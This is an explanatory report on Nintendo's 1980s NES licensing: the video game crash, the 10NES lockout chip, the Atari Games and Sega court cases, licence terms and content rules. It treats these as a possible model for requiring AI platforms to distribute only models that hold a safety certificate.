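# Nintendo's 1980s Console Licensing as a Model for Requiring Safety Certification of AI Models

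## What problem was Nintendo's licensing meant to solve?

In 1985 the Japanese company Nintendo brought its home console to the United States as the Nintendo Entertainment System, or NES. Other companies needed Nintendo's licence to make games for it, and a chip in the console enforced the rule. Nintendo chose this policy after the American market for home video games had shrunk by about 97 percent in three years. Nintendo's president, Hiroshi Yamauchi, blamed Atari, which had led the market, for letting anyone publish games for its machine.

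### Atari's open console

A console is a small computer that plugs into a television and mainly runs games. In the 1980s, players loaded a game by inserting a cartridge, a plastic case with a memory chip inside. A console is one kind of platform, a product or service through which other companies' products reach users. A company that makes games for a console it does not own is a third-party developer, and games made by the console's owner are first-party products. An owner that decides whose products may reach users through its platform is a gatekeeper.

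Atari did not plan to control who made games for its console, because it did not expect other companies to make them. It launched the console, the VCS (later renamed the 2600), in 1977 and at first made all the games itself. *How Nintendo Bled Atari Games to Death*, by the legal scholar Julien Mailland, explains that Atari sold the console at a loss and earned the money back on high-margin cartridges. A company that sold its own cartridges for the console would take some of that profit and leave Atari with the loss on the hardware.

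Former Atari staff made the first such cartridges. *The History Of Activision* (Fleming, 2007) tells the story mainly through David Crane, one of four programmers who quit. The four had learned from an internal sales memo that their games brought in 60 percent of Atari's $100 million in cartridge sales in one year. Crane's salary was $20,000. They asked Atari's president for recognition and better pay. He refused, and in 1979 they left to found Activision, the first third-party developer of console games. California employment law, which a 2025 review of Mailland's book *The Game That Never Ends* mentions, made leaving easier. Activision's first games went on sale in 1980.

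Atari sued the same year. According to Mailland, it tried claims over trade secret theft, copyright, trademarks and patents, and "nothing stuck". Accounts of how the case ended disagree. Fleming writes that Atari's complaint was thrown out after two years. Stilphen, in *The Great Market Crash*, a page on an Atari collectors' site, cites a magazine report of June 1982 that the companies had settled out of court, with Activision taking a long-term licence and reportedly paying a fixed royalty. The settlement is likelier, since it rests on a report from the time. Atari may well have got some money from Activision, but it did not get a court ruling that would keep other companies off its console, and a settlement with Activision would not have bound anyone else. The VCS had no technical lock either, so anyone who could work out how the machine ran could publish for it.

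Between June and December 1982, the number of games on sale for the Atari console rose from about 100 to more than 400. Crane remembered 30 new companies appearing in the six months between two trade shows, each with two or three million dollars of venture capital and programmers hired "off the street".

### The crash in figures

*Joystick Lives* (Gellene, 1988), in the Los Angeles Times, and *Video Games Revive and Makers Hope This Time the Fad Will Last* (Tannenbaum, 1988), in the Wall Street Journal, give the sales figures. Both appeared when the market was growing again. Their figures match exactly where they overlap, so they probably come from one industry source and should count as one piece of evidence.

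| Year | US home video game sales |
| --- | --- |
| 1982 | $3 billion |
| 1983 | $2 billion |
| 1985 | $100 million |
| 1986 | $430 million |
| 1987 | $1.1 billion |
| 1988 | $1.9 billion (Nintendo's forecast) |

Later accounts often give a slightly higher peak. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series, reports that revenue fell from $3.2 billion to about $100 million. Some accounts date the $3.2 billion to 1983, but on the 1988 figures sales peaked in 1982 and had already fallen by a third in 1983. People speak of "the crash of 1983" because the losses became public that year. That October, The Christian Science Monitor's *Video games blinking out* reported that the toy maker Mattel had lost $156 million in one quarter, nearly all of it on electronic games, and that Atari had lost over $500 million so far.

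The number of companies that failed is much less certain. The economists Kevin Boudreau and Andrei Hagiu, who study platform owners as private regulators, state that over 90 percent of game developers went bankrupt and that the market revived six years later. Both claims need correcting, or at least loosening. Jörnmark, Axelsson and Ernkvist (2005), in *Wherever Hardware, There'll be Games*, say only that most US video game companies left the market, and that the survivors were those able to move into neighbouring markets. Companies could leave without going bankrupt. Activision, for example, laid off staff and switched most of its effort to home computer games, but stayed in business. The fall of more than 90 percent is well attested for sales, but it is safer to say only that most developers left the market.

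As for the six years, the revival began sooner. The historian Jimmy Maher's essay *Generation Nintendo* has Nintendo selling 50,000 consoles in New York in the Christmas season of 1985, passing a million before the end of 1986, and selling 3 million more in the next year. Total US sales of home video games more than quadrupled between 1985 and 1986. Six years is about right only if "revived" means getting back to the old peak, since even the forecast for 1988 was more than a billion dollars short of it. (How much of the recovery Nintendo's licensing caused is a separate matter.)

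### Rival explanations

Crane blames bad games, which he says undercut the good ones on price. When the new companies failed, dealers bought their unsold cartridges for $3 each and sold them to shops for $4, and the shops sold them for $5 from barrels by the door. Crane cites an estimate that more than 20 million cartridges were in those barrels in a single Christmas season. A father whose child wanted the new Activision game could spend $40 on it or buy eight games from the barrel. "Sales of top of the line new games went to zero," Crane said.

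Crane was selling the $40 games, so he had a motive to complain about quality, but the complaint is widespread. Gellene and Tannenbaum both report a flood of poor and look-alike titles, and the Computer History Museum's *Toys "R" Us Store in Sunnyvale, CA* gives low quality and oversupply as joint causes.

Oversupply was a separate problem from poor quality, because 400 excellent games could also have been too many. Activision's president, Jim Levy, had expected a total market of about 60 million cartridges in 1982. Atari alone made roughly that number, and some fifty other companies made one or two million each, so output was around twice the expected demand or more. Console makers had also run short of new households to sell to. Gellene reports that a third of American households already had video games, and quotes the head of Atari's entertainment division, Michael Katz, calling the market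 "saturated".

Atari contributed to this glut itself, though accounts that blame reckless outsiders for ruining a healthy market tend to leave that out. The most notorious failure of the period, a game based on the film *E.T.*, was Atari's own product. The Engines of Our Ingenuity reports that Atari shipped four million copies and got three and a half million back. No rule about third-party developers would have prevented that. The Strong National Museum of Play's *What Video Game Crash* is right that one game could not have sunk the industry, but Atari misjudged demand so badly that it was partly responsible for its own troubles.

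Another explanation for the collapse is competition from home computers. The Strong National Museum of Play argues that the new console games could not compete with increasingly powerful personal computers, which were also getting cheap. In June 1983 Commodore cut the price of its Commodore 64 to $300, and some shops were soon selling it for $199. A family could get a machine that played games and did other things too. This probably did pull buyers away in 1983, but it is a weaker explanation of the whole collapse, because by 1987 the NES, which only played games, was far outselling every home computer. Simple boredom, the Christian Science Monitor's diagnosis at the time, is also hard to reconcile with console sales. Nintendo sold more than 2.5 million consoles in Japan in the eighteen months after July 1983, though Japanese players had not been through the same boom and may just have been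 less tired of games.

The explanations call for different remedies. Checking games before release would keep out bad ones, while limiting the number of titles would reduce a glut, whatever their quality, but neither would address competition from a $199 computer.

*Generation Nintendo* reports that Yamauchi thought Atari's great mistake was failing to lock its console. Atari lost sales of its own games and licence fees it could have charged, and its console's reputation suffered because the public did not distinguish between a console and its games. The first two losses were of income. Yamauchi called the console "really just a tool to sell software", and a company that thinks so has reason to control the software even if every outside developer is superb. Nintendo's licensing was therefore meant both to deal with bad games and to secure income from software.

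### The lemons problem

Economists' standard explanation for why bad games drive out good ones is the lemons problem, which George Akerlof set out in 1970 using the market for second-hand cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad will pay only an average price, and that price drives good producers out.

Take a market where half the games are worth $40 to a player and half are worth $5. (The two values are Crane's two prices; the rest of the example is invented.) On the shelf the boxes look equally promising. A buyer who picks one has an even chance of either kind, so a game is worth, on average,

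0.5 × $40 + 0.5 × $5 = $22.50,

and a sensible buyer pays no more than that. Suppose a good game costs its developer $30 a copy, counting the programmers' time, and a bad one costs $3. The good developer loses $7.50 on every copy and leaves. The bad developer makes $19.50 and stays. Once buyers catch on that only bad games remain, the price drops to $5. Players would gladly have paid $40 for something that cost $30 to make, and nobody makes it.

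In this example, screening could be imperfect and still work. If a share *q* of the games is good, buyers pay 5 + 35*q* dollars. A good developer needs at least $30, so *q* has to be at least 25/35, or about 71 percent. Starting from equal numbers of good and bad games, a gatekeeper that let in every good game could also let in up to 40 percent of the bad ones and still keep the good developers in business. But buyers would have to know about the screening and trust it, because otherwise they wouldn't pay more.

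The lemons model only partly fits the crash. It assumes that all games sell at one price, but in 1983 shops sold $5 games from a barrel alongside $40 boxed ones, and buyers could take the price as a hint of quality. Some parents may have known that the barrel held worse games and still decided that eight of them made a better present than one $40 game. That is ordinary price competition from a glut, and more information would not have prevented it. Good developers could also make themselves known. Activision put a real picture of the game on every box, credited the designer and kept its packaging consistent so that buyers would recognise the brand. The model describes fairly well what happened to an unknown company with a good game, but it is less convincing for Activision.

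### From cartridges to AI models

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called model weights, produced by training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers offer models in one of two ways. With hosted access, the model runs on its provider's computers and users send requests over the internet, so the provider can change or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People can then run and alter their own copies, which the developer cannot recall.

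Either way, developers often reach users through another company's platform, such as a cloud company's catalogue, where business customers choose among many developers' models, or a website that hosts weights for download. The platform's owner could refuse a model, much as Nintendo could refuse a game.

To do so on grounds of safety, it would need a basis for judging safety. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon or deceiving the people it works for. A safety certificate is a statement by a named body, the certifier, that a given version of a model met a stated safety standard. The certificate applies only to that version because further training can change how a model behaves.

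A bad cartridge disappointed the person who bought it, usually within the hour. A dangerous AI model may serve its buyer very well while injuring people who neither use the platform nor supply it. Economists call this an external cost, and this report calls it outside harm. Buyers have little reason to pay less for a product because it harms strangers, so the commercial pressure that moved Nintendo may be missing or much weaker for AI models. Could the companies that distribute AI models still refuse those without a safety certificate, as Nintendo refused games without a licence? What changes when the distributor also develops its own models?

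## How did Nintendo keep unapproved games off its console?

Nintendo put a chip in the NES that stopped the console from running any cartridge without a matching chip, and it kept the supply of matching chips to itself. Licensed developers gave their games to Nintendo, which made the cartridges and sold them back to the developers. The chip alone kept out Atari Games, which could design its own chips, for about two years. Once Atari Games got past the chip, Nintendo had to go to court to get Atari Games' cartridges off the shelves.

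### Inside the lock

A chip of this kind is a lockout chip, and Nintendo's program for it was 10NES. Nintendo's patent, *System for determining authenticity of an external memory*, on Google Patents, sets out the design. The chip in the console (the lock) and the chip in the cartridge (the key) are the same small processor running the same program. Only the wiring differs. One pin connects to ground in the console and to the power supply in the cartridge, and that determines which role each chip takes. The exchange then runs as follows:

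1. The player inserts a cartridge and switches on the power. The lock chip holds the console's game processor and picture processor in reset, a state in which neither can run anything.
2. The lock chip starts the key chip at a fixed point in its cycle. Both chips take their timing from one clock in the console, so from here on they work in step.
3. Each chip generates numbers from the same formula and the same starting conditions. The patent calls these numbers random, but two genuine chips always produce the same ones.
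4. The chips swap numbers, each does the same arithmetic on what it has received, and they swap the results.
5. The lock chip compares the cartridge's result with its own. The result has to be right and has to arrive at the right moment. If it is and does, the lock chip releases the two processors and the game starts.
6. While the game runs, the testing goes on. In each round a chip generates two new sets of numbers. One set picks a formula from a stored list, and the other supplies the values to put into it. A single wrong result puts the console back into reset.

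According to the hardware blog Nicole Express, Nintendo's consoles reset themselves every second if the cartridge had no proper key, which made the game unplayable.

The repeated rounds made guessing impractical. Suppose each answer were a number from 0 to 15, the range a 4-bit processor like Nintendo's handles in one step. A cartridge that guessed at random would pass one round with probability 1/16, and ten rounds in a row with probability 1/16¹⁰, or about one in a trillion.

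The design's weak point was that a company that knew the program did not have to guess. Modern consoles rely on cryptography, which lets a machine check a maker's signature without containing the secret needed to forge one. Nicole Express points out that in the 1980s American rules would have classed a console with such a lock as a munition, and that the calculations would have been hard for the NES's slow processor anyway. Nintendo's lock therefore depended on keeping the program secret, even though the company sold millions of copies of it, one in every console and one in every cartridge.

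The lock chip tested only the key chip, not the memory chips that held the game, so a game's quality had no effect on whether it would run. A successful test showed only that the cartridge had come from Nintendo or from someone who had copied Nintendo's chip. Any judgement of the game therefore had to happen before Nintendo made the cartridges.

### Why Nintendo made the cartridges itself

A licensee gave Nintendo the finished program. Nintendo put it into cartridges with key chips and sold the cartridges to the licensee, which sold them to shops. Mailland says Nintendo did this to keep the lock's code secret, and calls the arrangement "not efficient, but effective".

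Secrecy cannot be the only reason Nintendo made the cartridges itself. It could have sold licensees sealed key chips to put into their own cartridges, and those chips would have revealed no more than the ones in cartridges sold at any toy shop. But a licensee with loose chips could have put them in games Nintendo had never seen, made more copies than Nintendo wanted, or sold the spares to an unlicensed company. The console would have run all of these, since a key chip worked with any game. By making the cartridges, Nintendo supplied key chips only inside approved games and knew how many copies existed.

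Nintendo itself gave a reason of this sort, saying it had to control both the quality and the quantity of games, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nintendo Wins Court Order Halting Rivals*. Nicole Express notes that the rules were looser in Japan, where the original 1983 console had no lockout chip and licensees could still make their own cartridges. That fits either explanation, because without a lock Nintendo had no secret to guard and little power to insist on stricter rules.

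Some developers resented Nintendo's control of manufacturing more than anything else. According to the Los Angeles Times, Atari Games gave up its licence after Nintendo refused to let it increase its volume and manufacture its own games.

### How Atari Games got in

After the crash, Atari's owner, Warner, sold the home division and kept the arcade division, which became Atari Games. The buyer held the right to use the Atari name on home products, so Atari Games sold its home games through a subsidiary, Tengen.

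Judge Rader's opinion in *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc.* (1992), a federal appeal ruling, gives the fullest account of what Atari Games did next. In 1986 its engineers monitored the signals between the two chips but could not work out the program behind them. They then dissolved the chips layer by layer with chemicals and read the circuits under a microscope. This gave them the program as ones and zeros, but they still could not decipher it well enough to build a key.

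In December 1987 Atari Games took a licence from Nintendo. Nintendo manufactured three Tengen games, *Pac-Man*, *Gauntlet* and *RBI Baseball*, on its usual terms, which limited licensees to five new titles a year.

Atari Games kept trying to defeat the lock while it was a licensee. Nintendo had registered the 10NES program with the US Copyright Office, which holds copies of registered works. The Office's rules allowed a lawyer to obtain a copy for an actual or prospective lawsuit. Early in 1988 Atari's lawyer applied for the program, stating that Atari was the defendant in an infringement case in northern California and would use the copy only for that case. No such case existed, and Judge Rader ruled that a possible future lawsuit couldn't justify the request either, because Atari Games was then a licensee with no product that could have infringed anything.

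The Office handed over the source code, the version of a program that people can read. Atari's analysts used it to correct errors in their own transcription from the chips, and then wrote a program called Rabbit. They used a different programming language from Nintendo's. Rabbit also ran on a different, faster processor, so the programmers added pauses to keep it in step. Its signals were indistinguishable from those of a genuine key.

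In December 1988 Tengen announced that it would make its own cartridges, and Atari Games sued Nintendo for monopolising the market. Nintendo obtained its patent on the lock in January 1989 and sued in turn. Tengen's unlicensed cartridges stayed on sale until the spring of 1991, when Judge Fern Smith issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a case is decided. It required Tengen to stop selling the games and recall those already in shops.

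Tengen was a serious publisher, with Atari Games's arcade hits and the rights to others from Sega and Namco. Sunsoft, itself a Nintendo licensee, made one of Tengen's unlicensed games, *After Burner*. *Pac-Man* came out on the American NES three times, first from Tengen with a licence, then from Tengen without one, and in 1993 from Namco with a licence. Nicole Express describes the two Tengen versions as pretty much exactly the same game. The lock and the injunction thus kept out a game that Nintendo had already approved, after the publisher's relationship with Nintendo had changed.

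### What the courts decided about copying

Copyright protects the way a programmer has written a program, but only a patent can protect the idea behind it or how it works. In principle, then, a rival may find out how a lock works and write a different program that opens it. But studying the ones and zeros on a chip requires copying them out first, and the trial court had treated that copying as infringement.

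Rader disagreed. He held that reverse engineering, or taking a program apart to learn how it works, could be fair use, the exception in American copyright law for purposes such as research and criticism. The engineer had to have a lawful copy and could copy only what was necessary to understand the program's unprotected parts. On this reading, the law allowed Atari's engineers to peel the chips.

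Atari Games still lost. It had no right to the Copyright Office's copy, so neither that copy nor anything transcribed from it could count as fair use.

Rader also found that Nintendo was likely to prove that Rabbit was too similar to 10NES. Nintendo's key chip shuts down when it receives a wrong message, and Rabbit did the same, although a chip doesn't need this feature to open the console. Rabbit also contained equivalents of instructions that Nintendo had deleted from its own key chips in 1987. Atari Games replied that it wanted the extra code in case future consoles tested for it, but the court rejected this justification because it rested on a guess.

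The false statement also undermined Atari Games' defence that Nintendo was misusing its copyright to control other companies' games. Only a party that has itself behaved fairly, or has "clean hands" in legal terms, can raise that defence, and Rader thought Atari Games appeared ineligible.

Smith (2017), in *Reverse-Engineering The Industry*, thinks Atari Games would probably have won if it had not committed fraud. That is plausible on copyright, because engineers who had worked out the method honestly would have been very unlikely to reproduce instructions that Nintendo had discarded. But Atari's engineers had failed to work it out in 1986 and might never have succeeded. Nintendo also had a patent, and patent law makes no exception for people who work out for themselves how an invention works.

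The patent mattered more as the case went on. Patent Arcade's *Atari v. Nintendo* summarises the trial court's 1993 rulings. The judge held that copyright did not cover the data stream between the chips and that Atari Games could copy the parts of 10NES needed to produce it, but she also held that Rabbit infringed the patent. Atari Games argued that the patent was invalid because the invention was obvious. An earlier patent had described a similar electronic lock and suggested using it in video games, and the reset pins Nintendo added were common in the trade. The judge expected this argument to succeed at trial, but a jury rejected it two months later.

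The two companies settled in March 1994, before the court ruled on the remaining claims, including a claim that Nintendo's whole scheme broke competition law.

### Sega's weaker lock

Another publisher, the American company Accolade, got around a console's restrictions without lying to anyone and won in court. It wanted to make games for the Genesis, a console sold by Nintendo's Japanese rival Sega. According to Judge Reinhardt's opinion in *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.* (1992), Accolade considered a licence but dropped the idea because Sega would have been the only manufacturer of its games.

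Accolade bought a Genesis and three Sega cartridges, wired a device into the console to translate the programs into readable code, and looked for what the three programs had in common. Its engineers tested their conclusions by changing the code. They then wrote the manual that Accolade used to make its games. By their account, it described only what a cartridge had to do and contained none of Sega's code.

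Sega added a lock to a later version of its console. The lock checked each cartridge for the letters S-E-G-A in a particular place. If they were there, the console ran the game and displayed a message that Sega had made or licensed it. Accolade copied the code needed to pass this check, some 20 to 25 bytes in games of 500,000 bytes or more. Sega sued for copyright infringement, and for trademark infringement because the message was false when it appeared with Accolade's games.

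Sega won an injunction in April 1992 and lost it on appeal in August. Reinhardt held that taking a program apart is fair use when that is the only way to get at its unprotected elements and the copier has a legitimate reason, such as making compatible games. He blamed Sega for the false message because it had built a lock that competitors could not open without displaying it. Sega had shown the trial judge two cartridges that ran without the message, at an extra cost of about fifty cents, but would not say how they worked. The appeals court disregarded this method because no competitor knew it.

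The Los Angeles Times, in *Ruling Lets Sega Rival Copy Codes*, described this as effectively the first binding appeals court ruling on reverse engineering. Rader had accepted the principle a month earlier, but the reverse engineer lost that case.

Reinhardt considered the two decisions consistent and explained why Nintendo's lock had better protection. 10NES was an original program, and Nintendo had produced expert evidence that a program could be written in many other ways and still unlock the console. Sega's key was little more than a password, probably too short for copyright to cover, and there was no known way to unlock the console without it. Reinhardt also noted that a company that wants a monopoly over how something works has to meet the stricter requirements of patent law. Nintendo had met them, but Sega held no patent on the Genesis.

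Sega continued to license its console after losing the case. Smith reports that Accolade later signed a licence with Sega, and that another publisher, Electronic Arts, used its own reverse engineering of the Genesis to negotiate unusually good terms. A lawful way around the lock mainly let developers ask for better terms.

### Other unlicensed cartridges

Several smaller publishers got around Nintendo's lock without understanding it. Hackaday's *That Time Atari Cracked the Nintendo Entertainment System* (2018) recounts that Camerica, Color Dreams and Active Enterprises built circuits into their cartridges that stunned the lock chip with a burst of voltage. Camerica's circuit sent a negative voltage to the chip's reset line at power-on, which disrupted the chip's program long enough that it never reset the console. Some publishers in Europe and Australia used a simpler method, in which the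 player plugged a licensed cartridge into the unlicensed one and the licensed cartridge's key chip unlocked the console.

Nintendo responded by adding diodes to new consoles, which blocked the early Color Dreams circuits, but it could not change the consoles already in people's homes. Hackaday states that the voltage bursts were damaging players' consoles. Nicole Express treats damage as a theoretical risk that may still have deterred Tengen from using the method, because its parent company had enough money to be worth suing.

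Unlicensed games never appeared in anything like the numbers seen in 1982. The voltage trick was inexpensive and worked on many consoles, so something other than the chip must have discouraged publishers from making these games and shops from selling them.

Nintendo may have kept unapproved games off its console partly by pressuring retailers. Judge Norgle's opinion in *Atari Games Corporation v. Nintendo of America Inc.* (1990), from an earlier appeal in the same dispute, describes Atari's allegation that once Nintendo had its patent, it wrote to retailers, including Toys "R" Us and Bradlees, threatening to sue any that kept selling unauthorised cartridges. The trial court ordered Nintendo not to sue Atari's customers, but the appeals court cancelled that order because the trial court had relied on Atari's allegations and made almost no findings of fact.

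The evidence for the letters is therefore an accusation by an opponent in a lawsuit. The trial court said that documents supported Atari's allegations, but the allegations it listed concerned the licence terms, not the letters. Still, the accusation is easy to believe. American patent law lets an owner sue anyone who sells an infringing product, and Nintendo went to an appeals court to stay free to sue these shops. Such a letter could have been legal and still have frightened a toy chain that sold many licensed Nintendo games and had little reason to risk a lawsuit over a few Tengen titles.

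The recall of 1991 is much better documented, and it had the same effect, at least on Tengen's games.

### Why the lock held

Nintendo had the lock in place from the first console it sold in the United States. Atari could not have done the same by the time it wanted to, because millions of VCS consoles without a lock were already in use. Sega faced this difficulty when it added a lock to the Genesis after selling consoles without one. Accolade's first Genesis game, *Ishido*, would not run on the new console, but the earlier consoles did not check for the code. Nintendo had no such open consoles in America until 1993, when it released a version of the NES without the chip, late in the machine's life.

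Using a lock early also had a drawback. Nintendo could not replace the lock's program with a completely different one, because new consoles would then have rejected all the licensed cartridges that players already owned. Once Atari Games had a working key, it could unlock practically every NES in the country.

The lock also held because a game for the NES ran on nothing else. Someone who bought a blocked cartridge had no other machine to play it on. A publisher could rewrite the game for another console, but Nintendo had about 80 percent of the American market, and by Hackaday's figure a third of households owned an NES. (The weights of an AI model are not tied to one company's machine in this way.)

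But the chip and the market didn't stop Tengen, which was selling its own cartridges by the end of 1988. Nintendo had to go to court to stop it, which took more than two years. Nintendo won the injunction on copyright grounds, mainly because of how Atari Games had obtained the code. Its patent would probably have worked against a rival that had acted more honestly. That patent had a term of seventeen years from January 1989, so it had expired by July 2024, when a new company called Tengen Games released an unlicensed NES cartridge, *Zed and Zee*.

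## What did a developer have to accept to get a licence?

A company that wanted to sell games for the NES in the late 1980s had to submit each game and its packaging to Nintendo for approval. It then had to buy at least 10,000 cartridges of the game from Nintendo. It could release no more than five new games a year and had to keep each one off other consoles for two years. Only the approval requirement involved Nintendo looking at the game. The other terms affected how many games and cartridges reached the shops, who lost money on unsold stock, and what rival consoles could offer.

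David Sheff's *Game Over* (1993), a history of Nintendo that quotes both its executives and its licensees, gives the fullest account of the terms and is the best source for prices and the minimum order. GamesRadar+'s *The Top 7... Nintendo mistakes* also gives the minimum order as 10,000, but may well have taken the figure from Sheff. Judge Rader separately recorded the five-game limit, the two years' exclusivity and the rule that licensees bought their cartridges from Nintendo in the Atari Games case.

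### How the terms became stricter

Nintendo started licensing in Japan, where it sold the console as the Famicom, because it could not make enough games to meet demand. Yamauchi had resisted the idea. He worried that poor games would disappoint customers, but Sheff thinks his real reason was to keep all the profit for Nintendo.

The first six licensees (Namco, Hudson, Taito, Konami, Capcom and Bandai) made their own cartridges and paid a royalty on each one they sold. Some defective games reached the shops, and Yamauchi realised that he had also given away the profit on manufacturing, so he required later licensees to buy their cartridges from Nintendo. Minoru Arakawa, who ran Nintendo of America, and his colleague Howard Lincoln adopted that contract for the United States and added terms to it.

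| | Japan, first six licensees | Japan, later licensees | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maker of the cartridges | Licensee | Nintendo | Nintendo |
| Payment to Nintendo | Royalty of about 20 percent | About 2,000 yen a cartridge | $9 to $14 a cartridge |
| Minimum order | Not applicable | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Limit on new games | None | None | Five a year |
| Exclusivity | None | None | Two years |

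According to Sheff, Arakawa wanted the additions because a glut of games, many of them poor, had hurt Nintendo's business in Japan despite its controls there. Lincoln expected trouble over the new terms and consulted an outside lawyer, John Kirby, who thought Nintendo could get away with them.

Nintendo imposed the stricter Japanese terms on a console that had no lockout chip, so its bargaining power cannot have come from the chip alone. Sheff attributes it to the size of the market. Hudson had never sold more than 10,000 copies of a computer game, and its first Famicom game sold a million. In America, Nintendo had the chip from the start but few customers, and no company accepted its offer in 1985. The first licensees signed about half a year later. They were American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, and many had already dealt with Nintendo in Japan. Once the console was selling, the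 number of American licensees rose to 25 by the end of 1987 and to more than 60 in 1990. The chip let Nintendo turn developers away, but they accepted its terms to reach its customers.

### Paying for cartridges in advance

In America, Nintendo charged licensees $9 to $14 per cartridge, depending on how much memory the game needed. The price covered manufacture, printing, packaging and a royalty. Sheff estimates that Nintendo made about $5 on each NES cartridge it supplied to a licensee. His figures for Japan imply that it made more there, about 1,000 yen ($7) per cartridge, since the 2,000 yen price was roughly twice the cost of production.

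The first six Japanese licensees paid Nintendo a royalty on sales, which would shrink if a game flopped. Under later contracts, Nintendo earned its profit when it made the cartridges, whether or not shops sold them. At first it asked American licensees to pay half the price with the order and half on delivery. Later, most had to provide a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay, so Nintendo rarely had to wait for its money.

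A licensee that ordered the minimum of 10,000 cartridges at $12 each, a price within Sheff's range, would pay Nintendo $120,000. Sheff reports that licensees could sell to shops for more than twice what they paid. At a wholesale price of $25, the licensee would make $13 on each copy sold and recover the $120,000 after selling 4,800 copies.

It still has to pay for making the game. Sheff puts development at about $1 million, with several million more for marketing the biggest titles. Leaving marketing out, the licensee needs to sell

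$1,000,000 ÷ $13 ≈ 77,000 copies

to break even, so it cannot make money on a minimum order even if every cartridge sells. The next table applies the same illustrative prices to larger orders.

| Cartridges ordered | Paid to Nintendo | Licensee's result if all sell | Licensee's result if a quarter sell | Nintendo's profit in either case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $120,000 | Loses $870,000 | Loses $1.06 million | $50,000 |
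| 100,000 | $1.2 million | Gains $300,000 | Loses $1.58 million | $500,000 |
| 300,000 | $3.6 million | Gains $2.9 million | Loses $2.73 million | $1.5 million |

A development cost of $1 million is probably too high for the first licensees. Sheff reports that they sold an average of 75,000 copies of each game, which would mean a small loss in this example. Yet Bob Lloyd, who ran the licensee Data East, called the business "a license to steal". These companies were mostly converting arcade games they already owned, which must have cost much less than designing new ones. If development cost $200,000, the licensee would break even at about 15,400 copies and make $775,000 by selling 75,000.

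A cautious licensee could order 10,000 cartridges and wait to see how they sold. But Nintendo could be slow to fill a second order, and players might have lost interest by the time it arrived. Lloyd asked for permission to place repeat orders of fewer than 10,000, and Lincoln refused. Licensees that hoped for a hit therefore had to risk a large first order. Electronic Arts, a successful publisher of computer games, held out until 1990 and then spent $4 million on its first order, for a single game. That equalled the value of its entire stock of finished computer games, some five hundred titles. At $9 to $14 each, $4 million would have bought about 285,000 to 445,000 cartridges.

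Advance payment did little to separate good games from bad ones, since a rich company could pay for either, but it could have restrained a glut. The start-ups that rushed into the Atari market in 1982 had two or three million dollars each, easily enough for a minimum order from Nintendo. But many companies in that market made a million cartridges or more, and a million at $12 each would have cost $12 million before any reached a shop.

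Nintendo could also make fewer cartridges than licensees wanted. It did so from May 1988, blaming a worldwide shortage of memory chips. Some companies that had ordered a million cartridges received one or two hundred thousand. Hiroshi Imanishi, a Nintendo manager in Japan, said the company evaluated the games to decide how many cartridges each would get.

Licensees accused Nintendo of inventing or exaggerating the chip shortage. They had some reason to be suspicious, because Nintendo's head of marketing, Peter Main, had recommended keeping supplies of popular games below demand. But the shortage affected the whole electronics industry, and Nintendo postponed some of its own games, including *Super Mario Bros. 3*. As the shortage eased, Nintendo could have bought more chips at higher prices, but where it had promised licensees a fixed price per cartridge, it waited rather than accept a smaller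 profit.

Nintendo's income from cartridges was large. *Generation Nintendo* gives sales of 33 million NES cartridges in 1988. At $5 per licensed cartridge, Nintendo's profit from licensing was less than $165 million, because some of the cartridges sold were its own games. It also made a profit on those.

### What Nintendo checked

Yamauchi said the controls were there to ensure "no dirty games, no games with bugs or bad design". Those are three separate requirements, because a game can work perfectly and be dull, or be excellent and offend people.

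Nintendo's checks for faults are the least well documented of its requirements in the 1980s. FindLaw's *License Agreement for Game Boy Advance* (2015) reproduces a later, more specific contract, which Nintendo offered an American publisher for a handheld console launched in 2001. The publisher had to hand over a prototype, all the on-screen text, and a description of every cheat, backdoor and hidden feature. Nintendo then checked whether the game ran without errors and, separately, whether it met the guidelines of the industry's ratings board. The evaluation clause doesn't require a game to be enjoyable, so by then Nintendo had either dropped quality as a formal condition or left it out of the contract.

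The American licence subjected licensees' games to a forty-point evaluation of quality. Nintendo had first used the evaluation on its own Japanese games, to decide which would suit Americans. Shigeru Ota, an employee, adapted the scoring system from one in Japan, with eight categories worth up to five points each. He and two colleagues, Don James and Howard Phillips, played each game until they had a feel for it, and then scored it for such things as challenge, graphics and fun. They sent some games back for revision and rejected others. If they had doubts, they asked a larger group, mostly staff who advised players by telephone. If doubts remained, Arakawa watched from behind a one-way mirror as children played the game.

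Scoring a game by adding up points lets its strengths offset its weaknesses. That is reasonable for entertainment value, where excellent graphics may make up for a thin story. But a fault that stops a game from loading, or content that Nintendo banned, needs a pass-or-fail test.

Arakawa claimed that Nintendo was right about games more than 90 percent of the time. This claim is hard to trust, both because he was judging his own system and because a high score could itself help a game sell. Nintendo's evaluations influenced how much space a game got in the company's magazine, *Nintendo Power*, and, during the shortage, how many cartridges it got.

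The evaluators could still be useful to a developer. Electronic Arts sent them *Immortal*, an adventure game by Will Harvey about an elderly wizard. The evaluators wanted more music, battles shown on the screen, more than one life for the wizard and a scoring system. Harvey thought most of this sensible and accepted everything except the scoring. His colleague Bing Gordon, who had initially had reservations about Nintendo, gave its rating system about ninety out of a hundred for fairness. But the evaluators' requests also extended to deliberate design choices. Harvey had given the wizard a single life because he wanted players to be careful.

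### Rules about taste

Nintendo of America told developers that since 1988 it had tested the content of all games. Legends of Localization, a site about game translation, reproduces the written rules from about 1994. By then the rules covered later consoles as well as the NES, and Nintendo described its standards as evolving, so the wording may differ from what developers saw in the 1980s.

The rules barred nudity, profanity, graphic death, excessive violence, illegal drugs, tobacco, alcohol and political messages. A sports game could not even show a beer advertisement on the stadium wall. The rules also barred religious symbols, including crosses and any mention of God, Satan or Buddha, but allowed Roman gods. Nintendo reserved the right to make exceptions where a game's context required them.

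In the Japanese version of *Final Fantasy*, players revived dead companions at a church. In the American version, the church became a clinic and the priest no longer wore religious dress. Tanooki Site's *Nintendo’s Era of Censorship* shows a nude statue in *Super Castlevania IV* that was clothed for the game's American release in 1991. Sheff's examples include changes few people would regret. Nintendo's staff turned the American Indians the player had to slaughter in *Gumshoe* into generic villains, and changed the skin tone of the only thief in *Casino*, who had been black.

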